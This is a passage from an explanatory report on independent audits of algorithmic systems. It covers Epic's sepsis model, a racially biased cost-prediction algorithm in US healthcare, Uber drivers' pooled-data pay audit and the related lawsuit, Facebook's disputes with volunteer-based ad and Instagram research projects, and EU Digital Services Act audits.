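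| | Encounters | Retrained locally | AUC | Correct alerts when the model catches about 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

This time the results supported the provider's figures. Epic had told Wong and colleagues to expect an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. They also ran the old version on the same patients, and its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new version's at every site. When they counted only scores from before staff showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found little or no drop in AUC when they excluded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first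 lactate test.

Most alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. Roughly 40 of every 1,000 patients in Wong's Michigan sample developed it. The model would catch 60 per cent of those 40, or 24, and wrongly flag 17 per cent of the other 960, or 163. About 13 per cent of the 187 alerts would be correct.

The new AUCs are also hard to compare with the old 0.63 because the 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the newer samples include many people who visited the emergency department and went home. These people are often easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, they made up 68 per cent of the sample, and the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

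Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores are unreliable. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches 42 per cent of the total.

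Tuttle and colleagues showed that an audit's results depend heavily on how the auditor counts repeated predictions. The usual method keeps only the highest score from each stay. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took that score from the eight hours before onset. If a patient triggers false alarms on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis shortly after an alert on Wednesday, this method records one success and no errors. They then checked each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This describes nurses' work better, because nurses experience alerts one at a time. With the hourly method, the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from six to 24. Wong and colleagues, whose sites had retrained the model, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a similar method and a four-hour window.

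The old results still matter to some patients because Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were using the first version. It reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The sepsis studies measured how well a model predicted its target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that an accurate prediction of the wrong target can also do harm. The researchers studied commercial software that many US health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as closer attention from nurses and doctors. They had the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

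The software gave each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for the programme, and those above the 55th percentile could join if their doctor agreed. But the score predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

That assumption is broadly true, but the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and the programme admits anyone with an expected cost of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five.

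At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the patients the software selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

The researchers found the gap only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and test results. An auditor with only the scores and the bills would have missed it, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, and the software was working as its manufacturer had designed it to. Relman Colfax had no comparable second measure at Upstart. The loan records showed whether borrowers had repaid, but not whether the applicants Upstart refused could have afforded a loan.

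The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a new target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to continue the work without payment and to include the improvements in later versions.

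This is a much better response than most auditors get, perhaps because the fix was easy. It needed a different target but no new data or method. It also threatened nobody's profits, whereas Upstart's partners stood to lose money under a fairer model. However, a trial on old records doesn't show that hospitals received the improved version. The paper also refers to the company only as the manufacturer, so patients couldn't tell from the paper whether their hospital used the software.

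### What outcome data can miss

Outcomes are harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the prediction may then count as correct even if the doctor would otherwise have waited and found no sepsis. An alert can also lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes the alert look false.

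Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids both problems. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They found that the rate of sepsis stayed steady after the switch, which suggests that the new alerts didn't create many extra cases.

No version of this test finds patients with untreated sepsis, because they never meet its definition of sepsis. Banks similarly lack outcomes for the applicants they turn away, but a hospital is missing less information because it keeps records on patients the model scored as low risk.

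None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the alerts save lives. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study of Epic's model has suggested a benefit. It found 44 per cent lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after the alerts began, but it compared periods before and after, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

### The hospital as a stand-in for patients

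A hospital is better placed than most operators to audit on behalf of users. It has data on patients' outcomes, it employs people who can tell whether a diagnosis makes sense, and it wants to avoid deaths from sepsis, partly because federal agencies judge it on how it handles the disease. Individual clinicians cannot replace a systematic test. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that they see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how the model performs across a population.

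But the hospital has its own interests to protect. A dispute over one model could damage its relationship with Epic, which supplies its medical records system, and replacing that system would be a huge undertaking. Switching off the sepsis model is much easier, but a rival model still has to work inside Epic's software. Singh praised Epic for letting customers run their own models there, but argued that a company that both controls the platform and sells models on it deserves closer scrutiny.

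Liability can give a hospital reasons both to test a sepsis alarm and to avoid testing it. The hospital may have to pay when staff miss a case of sepsis, so it has a reason to want an accurate alarm. But if it tests the alarm, finds that it misses two in three cases and keeps using it, a patient's lawyer could use the test as evidence. Some company lawyers reason the same way about testing for discrimination.

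Official quality measures can also distort what a hospital looks for. Dutta and colleagues found that the new version had an AUC of 0.94 under the sepsis definition used for Medicare's quality reporting, but 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis. A hospital that wanted to make the software look good could publish only the higher figure. The hospital using the cost-predicting software had all the data needed to find the racial gap, but no one found it until researchers looked at illness instead of spending.

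The hospitals in these studies are also unusual in having researchers who can test the model. Many other hospitals use sepsis models without testing them locally, and published results from elsewhere are only a rough guide. For example, to catch 60 per cent of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at one site and 37 at another. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists to run such tests. A small hospital may not be able to afford a data scientist, and Epic could help by building a standard test into the software.

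The 2021 sepsis study and the work of Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' data but did not otherwise involve patients. Ethics boards waived patient consent for several of the later studies because the risk to patients was minimal. Waiving consent is sensible for research on existing records, since a sample of volunteers would be less representative. But it left hospitals and researchers to decide which errors to count and how many false alarms were worth one more early diagnosis. Patients could in principle pool their own records, as Uber drivers have done, but those who died because an alarm came too late could not contribute.

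## Uber drivers pool their data and appoint others to analyse it

Uber's software offers a driver trips many times a day and shows the pay for each. But one driver's trips can't show whether Uber has changed what it pays drivers in general, so 258 drivers in the UK let researchers study their records together. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used these records to audit Uber's pay without the company's permission. Uber is both the provider and the operator of the software. The drivers are users, and so are the passengers, since the same software sets their fares.

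When Uber started in the UK, it based fares on time and distance and took a fixed 20 per cent of each fare, which it later raised to 25. It began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses the location, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and forbade drivers to ask passengers.

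### How the records reached the researchers

People in the EU and the UK can make a data subject access request to demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Each driver signed an affidavit allowing Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to make this request and receive the answer. Its founder, James Farrar, is a former Uber driver who helped win the 2021 Supreme Court case that gave Uber's UK drivers the rights of workers.

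Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, most of them tables from different parts of its systems. The researchers wrote a program that cleaned and joined the files. Worker Info Exchange ran it in its own office, on a laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. For the audit, the researchers received a version of the data without names or email addresses, in which a code replaced each driver's Uber ID. Worker Info Exchange could still identify the driver behind each record, but the researchers could not.

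OpenSCHUFA had relied on people to forward their records, and most of the records never arrived. Worker Info Exchange received the files directly, so no driver could forget to forward them. Drivers could still benefit from the project without contributing their data, but those who took part could also learn something about their own work.

Drivers also needed someone to compel Uber to release their data. Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver from near Lille, told Swissinfo in *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland* that Uber had denied or only partly met each of his requests for his own data. Worker Info Exchange had taken Uber to court over such refusals. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, reports that the court held in April 2023 that trade secrets do not justify withholding information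 needed to explain an automated decision. That October, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Few university researchers could have fought such a case, and Binns and colleagues advise others to work with a specialist organisation.

### What the drivers wanted to know

The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years and regularly spent days at its office. They drew simple charts from the records and discussed them with 15 of the organisation's members in a session led by one researcher and one organiser.

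The drivers objected mainly to Uber's definition of working time, which covers only the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. The employment tribunal in the Supreme Court case had also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a trip. Drivers at the session called the chart line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line", so the audit measured pay under both definitions.

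Drivers' other suspicions became questions for the audit. One driver had earned £32 from a trip that cost the passenger £64, which suggested Uber was taking far more than 25 per cent. Several drivers blamed longer waits on a recruitment drive, and some thought the software sent fewer offers to drivers who turned trips down.

### Pay per hour

The audit used files that Uber had supplied between October 2023 and December 2024. They covered more than 1.5 million trips, with at least 100,000 for each year from 2016 to 2024. Binns and colleagues compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it, adjusting for inflation:

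| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available (the tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only driving to pickups and carrying passengers (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs of running a car, which drivers pay themselves.

The two rows differ because drivers spend part of their logged-in time waiting. Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of logged-in time that was busy, which was about 60 per cent before the change and 53 per cent afterwards. If that share had stayed at 60 per cent, drivers would have earned about £21.54 per logged-in hour in the second year. Lower pay for busy time therefore accounts for about 66p of the £3.14 fall, and longer waits account for the other £2.48. The split is approximate because it uses averages, but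 it suggests that about four-fifths of the loss came from longer waits.

If Uber recruited many more drivers in 2023, as those at the session believed, waits could have grown even under the old fares, so the change in fares may not explain all of the loss. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so it has little reason to limit the number of drivers on the road.

### Uber's share of the fare

Uber maintains that the share of fares it keeps has been stable for years. This is true of the mean, which Binns and colleagues found was 25 per cent after dynamic pricing, the same as the old fixed rate. But the median had risen to 29 per cent. A few low shares can hold down the mean while most of the others rise. On some trips, Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

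Even a constant mean can hide a transfer of money, because it counts a cheap trip and an expensive one equally. Suppose a driver makes two trips:

| Fare | Uber's cut | Uber receives | Uber would have received at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10% | £1 | £2.50 |
| £30 | 40% | £12 | £7.50 |
| £40 in total | 25% on average | £13 | £10 |

The two cuts average 25 per cent, the same as before, but Uber receives £13 of the £40, or 32.5 per cent, so the driver loses £3. The records also showed Uber taking a higher percentage of more expensive trips.

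The researchers also calculated how much Uber kept from fares, after paying the driver, for each hour a driver was on a trip. This surplus rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber's other costs come out of the surplus, so it isn't profit. The comparison is limited because higher fares would raise the surplus even if Uber still took 25 per cent of every trip, and because the earlier period includes the pandemic. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers adjusted the surplus for inflation, as they did the pay figures.

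Uber's own figures for its share are lower partly because it deducts discounts to passengers. If a trip's full fare is £20, the passenger has a £3 discount and the driver gets £14, Uber's share is £6 by the audit's method and £3 by Uber's. Binns and colleagues argue that the full fare is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Using the full fare is a reasonable way to measure how much of a trip's value goes to the driver, but Uber's method better measures what Uber earns.

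### Which drivers lost

Only 114 of the drivers had records for both the year before the change and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay across the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07.

Binns and colleagues describe this 8 per cent fall as larger than the fall for all drivers, which was 14 per cent. They adjusted the all-driver figures for inflation but don't say whether they adjusted these, which might explain the mismatch.

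The paper also reports growing inequality, since the 93 drivers who became worse off and the 21 who didn't had earned similar amounts before 2023. This is weaker evidence than the general decline, because groups sorted by whether their pay later rose or fell will diverge even if the changes are random. Random changes would not normally leave 93 of 114 drivers worse off. Drivers who earned the same or more tended to accept a somewhat higher share of the trips they were offered, which fits the suspicion that Uber penalises refusals but doesn't establish it.

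To test whether pay had become less predictable, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay in another. They scored the models by R-squared, where 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse still. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers concluded that what drivers had learned about good times and places to work might no longer help them.

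The full results don't fit well with the explanation that dynamic pricing made old knowledge useless, because some models trained on old trips still worked on later ones. One trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, close to the 0.89 of a model trained on 2023 trips. The models may simply have been unstable.

### What Uber still controlled

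The files came from Uber's own systems, which makes them better evidence than drivers' memories or screenshots. But Uber decided what to record and how to label it. The files contained no identifier linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers had to match the two by their times. They could not match some other charges, such as reimbursed congestion fees.

A bigger problem is that the audit has no figures on Uber's share of fares for the last year before dynamic pricing, which would have been the best year to compare. Until February 2022, a field called "original fare" held the price the passenger paid, and a separate entry showed Uber's commission. The field then stopped matching passengers' fares, and the commission entries disappeared. Around the same time, following the Supreme Court ruling, Uber introduced new terms under which passengers paid Uber instead of the driver. Drivers and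 passengers confirmed that the field began to match fares again in February 2023.

Like OpenSCHUFA, the researchers had less than black-box access. They could not submit the same invented trip for two drivers and compare the offers, so they had no way to test whether Uber offers lower pay to drivers it expects to accept it.

### Volunteers, causes and Uber's reply

The 258 drivers are a small part of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and they volunteered. A driver whose pay has fallen has more reason to contact a campaign group than one who is doing well. The sample's mix of ages and sexes was similar to other figures for Uber drivers, but the volunteers may still have differed from other drivers in how satisfied they were.

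The audit also cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Binns and colleagues write that passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and the drivers' own behaviour may all have changed at the same time. The University of Oxford was less careful in its press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), which stated that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings.

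In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip and get a weekly summary of what they and Uber received. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) also quotes Uber as saying that UK drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before.

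Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls. If drivers together work 20 per cent more hours and earn 5 per cent more, their average hourly pay falls by 12.5 per cent. A driver who knows the pay for a trip in advance also doesn't know how long the wait for the next one will be. Uber holds the data for all its UK drivers, so it could have answered the audit more convincingly by publishing their hourly pay under both definitions of working time.

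### The claim in Amsterdam

In November 2025, WIE International, a Dutch foundation set up under the Worker Info Exchange name, sent Uber a formal letter threatening legal action. The European Trade Union Confederation announced in *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) that it was cooperating with the foundation. On 2 September 2026 the foundation filed a collective action at the district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

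WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an official extract from the writ, defines the group as everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026) puts the group at about 241,000 drivers.

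WIE International alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates trips by computer alone. EU data protection law forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with some exceptions. The foundation also alleges that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and that it sent the data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023. It wants Uber to stop using automated decisions and drivers' data in this way, destroy the data concerned, compensate drivers for lost income and distress, and hand over what it gained from their data.

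To estimate the lost income, the foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera, which used trip records obtained through access requests. In its preliminary report, Oxera found that 66.7 per cent of the UK drivers in the data had lost income, on average £5,337 a year each. The equivalent figures for the Netherlands were 48 per cent and €7,508. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026), a trade press report, gives the affected drivers' hourly losses as £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

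These averages cover only the drivers who lost money. If the remaining third of UK drivers had neither gained nor lost, the average loss across all UK drivers would be 0.667 × £5,337, or about £3,560. If some of them gained, the average loss would be smaller. An average over the drivers who lost money is appropriate for estimating what Uber might owe them, but it doesn't describe what happened to a typical driver, since slightly more than half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose money.

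Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations. It told reporters that it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting or refusing trips to set pay offers. It said dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. Lawyers for the drivers will probably quote Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who told investors that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Both statements could be true if Uber uses behaviour to decide who sees a trip but not how much the trip pays. The drivers' claim also covers how Uber allocates trips, which its denial about prices doesn't address.

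The Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million the previous month for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without adequate notice. Uber plans to appeal. The decision concerned deactivations and doesn't settle whether dynamic pay is lawful.

### Who can dismiss the agent

Drivers chose Worker Info Exchange by signing its form, and Worker Info Exchange chose the researchers. The BBC reported that Worker Info Exchange had commissioned the study, but the paper describes a partnership and credits the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, with supporting the work. Charitable foundations funded Worker Info Exchange. Uber provided no money, so this was a third-party audit even in the strict sense. The drivers provided none either, so they could not have ended the work by refusing to pay. Binns and colleagues describe no vote or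 other procedure by which drivers could replace the people acting for them.

Drivers who sign WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, which the foundation drew up before it filed the lawsuit, give the foundation an exclusive mandate to sue, negotiate and settle. The foundation alone decides on strategy and can reject a settlement it considers too low. It can also tell the court whether the driver will be bound by the outcome.

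A litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, covers the costs, so drivers pay nothing in advance and nothing if the claim fails. If the claim succeeds, the funder recovers those costs and receives a success fee of up to 25 per cent of the drivers' compensation, or 22.5 per cent for union members. The foundation will try to make Uber pay the costs and the fee. If it can't, a driver awarded £4,000 could lose £1,000 to the fee, plus a share of the costs.

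A driver can cancel by email at any time, but drivers who cancel after the claim was filed still owe the fee and the costs on any compensation they receive. This protects the funder from drivers who might leave just before a payment, but it also means that dissatisfied drivers can no longer threaten to leave without paying. The foundation may drop a driver's case at any time, but it then gives up the fee.

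The funder's interests are close to the drivers' on compensation but may differ on other matters. Suppose Uber offered either £200 million, or £100 million and a promise to show its cut of every fare. A 25 per cent fee would give the funder £50 million from the first offer and £25 million from the second. A driver who expects to work for Uber for another ten years might prefer the second. The contract lets the foundation decide, and the foundation needs the funder's money to continue.

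Drivers who dislike these terms may soon have an alternative. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber’s €825m ‘robo-firing’ fine signals next gig economy battle, DRA warns*, a rival group led by Yaseen Aslam, the lead claimant in the Supreme Court case, is preparing its own action for UK drivers. But a driver who has given one group an exclusive mandate can't simply join the other.

The court will also examine whether the foundation is a suitable representative. Shortly before the filing, the Dutch Supreme Court found that an appeal court had set too low a standard for this in another privacy case, according to the law firm Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026). WIE International may therefore have to show broader support among drivers. In a separate case that ended in January 2026, a group of drivers sided with Uber and supported its argument that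 they were independent entrepreneurs, according to Eurofound's *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

### Whether the campaign shaped the results

Worker Info Exchange wanted evidence against dynamic pay, and the 15 drivers who helped choose the questions were its members. This probably affected what the audit measured. A study designed by Uber might have measured how quickly passengers get a car or how much drivers value choosing their own hours.

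There is less sign that the drivers' role affected the answers. Binns and colleagues reported pay under Uber's definition of working time, which made the fall in pay look much smaller. They confirmed that Uber's mean share had not changed, included the 21 drivers who gained, and said they could not establish a cause. Oxera, working for a claimant with a direct interest in large losses, found that a smaller share of UK drivers were worse off than the audit had found, though it used a different dataset and covered a different period.

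The campaign's own statements were less careful than the audit. Worker Info Exchange announced that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. It based this figure on a worldwide rise in Uber's commission from 20 to 30 per cent, although the audit had found that the mean commission in the UK stayed at 25 per cent. Readers who saw the estimate alongside the study could easily have assumed that the researchers had calculated it. Trade unions also brought the material to a wider audience. The TUC's *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026) drew its evidence partly from Worker Info Exchange, and the TUC described the Oxford study as the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK.

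Binns and colleagues say they have published their code and data on GitHub. This is a useful safeguard for users who can't check the work themselves, because others can do it for them. An expert hired by Uber, or a sceptical driver with some training, could recalculate Uber's share with discounts deducted or investigate the odd results of the prediction models. However, publishing the code doesn't correct for any bias in which drivers volunteered. The original files also have to stay private, so outsiders must trust the steps that turned them into the published data.

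### What an auditor owes the users

An auditor who works for users should let them help decide what to measure, because they know things an outsider would miss, such as the distinction between waiting and working. But letting them decide the results as well would hurt them. Uber can check any figure against its own records, and one exaggerated number would give it a reason to dismiss the rest.

The auditor also has to protect the people who supply the data. Nearly ten years of trip records can show where someone lives and when they are at home. Drivers risk retaliation from a company that can cut off their income. The researchers therefore discussed this risk with Worker Info Exchange and removed the details they didn't need.

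Consent should be specific as well. Aslam's group argues that drivers should know why a campaign needs their data, how it will use the data and who will have access. It also argues that drivers should not leave one system that exploits their data for another they can't inspect. Drivers signed the affidavits for advocacy and research. If an organisation later wants to use such records in a claim for damages, with a funder who takes a share, it should ask the drivers for consent again.

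Drivers also need clear information about who the claim covers. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the website for the claim, invited drivers from 31 countries to join, but the writ covers only seven. A driver in Spain or Italy could sign up without realising that the case does not cover them.

Conflicts among the users themselves are harder to resolve. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay for drivers could mean higher fares for passengers, and that shorter waits for work could mean fewer drivers. An auditor can't resolve these conflicts, but can report results separately for each group, so that an average doesn't hide the 21 drivers who gained or the newcomers who might lose the work altogether.

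### Shipt Calculator and FairFare

Two American projects have pooled workers' data without relying on access requests. Shipt Calculator, which Dana Calacci and others built with non-profit worker groups, lets workers on the delivery platform Shipt record their pay and share the combined figures. Shipt's new pay algorithm affected workers unevenly, as Uber's did. FairFare, which Calacci also worked on, gathers data from US drivers to estimate how much of each fare the ride-hailing companies keep.

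Both depend on volunteers, as do projects that collect people's browser data to study online platforms. Neither has to wait for a company to answer a legal demand, and a worker can contribute without appointing anyone to act for them. Access requests, however, can produce a longer history and details of how the company classifies a worker that never appear in the app.

Binns and colleagues credit FairFare with influencing a 2024 Colorado law that requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Such a rule helps every driver in the state, including those who never shared data.

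## Online platforms: volunteers' data, company-paid auditors and European law

Unlike gig workers, who can compare their earnings, users of a social network would have to compare what they see. Platforms such as Instagram and TikTok predict which posts and advertisements will hold each person's attention and put those first. The platform is both provider and operator, and its users include people who post for a living as well as people who only watch. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, point out that each person's feed is unique and that people usually look at it alone, so nobody can assume that their neighbours see the same things.

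Researchers can study many feeds at once if users install a browser add-on that copies what appears on their screens. Facebook (now Meta) resisted two projects that worked this way in 2021.

### The Ad Observatory

New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising with the help of volunteers, who installed a browser extension called Ad Observer that copied the ads Facebook and YouTube showed them. The extension also copied Facebook's explanation of why a person was seeing each ad, which can reveal how the advertiser chose its audience. Edelson (2021), in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, told a US congressional committee that 16,000 people had volunteered.

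Facebook already published an archive of political advertisements, but the volunteers' data showed that more than 100,000 were missing from it. Facebook had left out some kinds on purpose, including advertisements from organisations it classed as news publishers and posts that advertisers paid influencers to make. The archive may also have lacked advertisements that no volunteer saw. The volunteers were not a random sample of Facebook's users, so the figure doesn't show what share of all political advertisements was missing.

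On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Facebook had warned the team before the launch that the extension would break its terms of service, which forbade automated data collection, and had later given the team 45 days to stop. Clark wrote that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other data about people who had neither installed it nor consented. Clark also cited Facebook's privacy programme under a Federal Trade Commission order.

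Edelson replied that these people were advertisers, whose names and pages appear on advertisements that Facebook treats as public. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* supports this account. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. The code was public, so anyone could check this.

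The argument about the order failed within two days. Sam Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the Commission, told Facebook's chief executive in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021) that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, and noted that Facebook had since corrected its claim. In *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's litigation director asked the company to write such an exception into its terms. The accounts were still suspended when Edelson testified in late September.

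Facebook had offered the team its own dataset on how advertisers targeted people during the 2020 US election, and Clark called it more comprehensive than the volunteers' data. It may well have been better for studying targeting, but researchers can't find out what Facebook has left out by studying data that Facebook selected.

The extension kept working after the suspension, so volunteers could still send the researchers data on what they saw. But the team lost access to the software interface to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts. These had provided much of the data that the researchers compared with the volunteers' contributions.

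### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

AlgorithmWatch, one of the two groups behind OpenSCHUFA, began collecting data from Instagram, which Facebook owns, in March 2020. Some people who used Instagram to find customers suspected that their photos reached few followers unless they showed skin.

Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* describes the first test. Twenty-six volunteers installed an add-on and followed some of 37 professional content creators. The add-on opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded which posts were at the top. Of the 1,737 posts the creators published between February and May, 21 per cent contained pictures of women in bikinis or underwear or of bare-chested men. Such posts made up 30 per cent of what the volunteers saw from the same accounts. The average revealing post therefore appeared about 1.6 times as often as the average other post.

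Facebook called the research flawed and said that Instagram ranks posts by what each user has shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". If personal taste were the whole explanation, the pattern should have varied between volunteers, but it was similar for most of them, though a small minority saw a more balanced mix. The 26 volunteers may, however, have had similar tastes. Instagram may also have promoted these posts because other users had liked them, without measuring skin at all, though the effect on a food entrepreneur trying to reach customers would be the same. Kayser-Bril cites a Facebook patent that mentions using a person's "state of undress" to predict engagement, which shows that engineers thought of the method but doesn't establish that Instagram used it.

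About 1,500 people eventually installed the add-on. AlgorithmWatch also reports that politicians probably reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook also denied this finding. According to AlgorithmWatch, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used the volunteers' data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's terms of service and would lead to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. Facebook also argued that the add-on violated EU data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were only sharing their own feeds and that its server deleted such data on arrival. This reply addresses the concern about storing strangers' photos well, but it is weaker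 on the legal point because the data still left the volunteers' browsers before the server deleted it.

AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised copies. It said a group of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. In Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*, Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its terms. The prospect of a lawsuit was enough to end the study without any court ruling on the privacy dispute.

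### The yearly audit under Article 37

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 made outsiders less dependent on a platform's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to have an audit every year, and Article 40 opens their data to researchers.

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. The platform pays for the audit, which covers the Act's rules on matters such as advertising, the protection of minors and the assessment of risks to society. The fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The same firm may audit a platform for up to ten years in a row.

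Platforms choose their auditors. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform itself checks whether a candidate is independent enough. Upstart needed the agreement of two civil rights groups to replace its monitor, but a platform can hire a different firm the following year. The ten-year limit on auditing the same platform also gives an auditor a long time to want to keep its client. Gujarat's limit was three years, and it did not prevent false reports.

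*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classes audits by contractors as second-party audits, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues do. It warns of "audit washing" by firms that cater to their clients' interests. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY audited Facebook and the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter.

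These auditors have far better access than any volunteer project. The platform must give them the data they need, including personal data, and access to its staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments. It must also explain the relevant algorithms. The audit report includes the contract between the platform and the auditor as an annex, so readers can see what the auditor agreed to do.

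The auditor reaches a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an audit covers 40 obligations and a platform has a 95 per cent chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, so it would receive a negative opinion in roughly seven years out of eight. A platform that broke half of the rules would receive the same opinion. The Commission hoped that publishing the reports would help the public compare platforms, but readers can do so only by reading the conclusions on each obligation.

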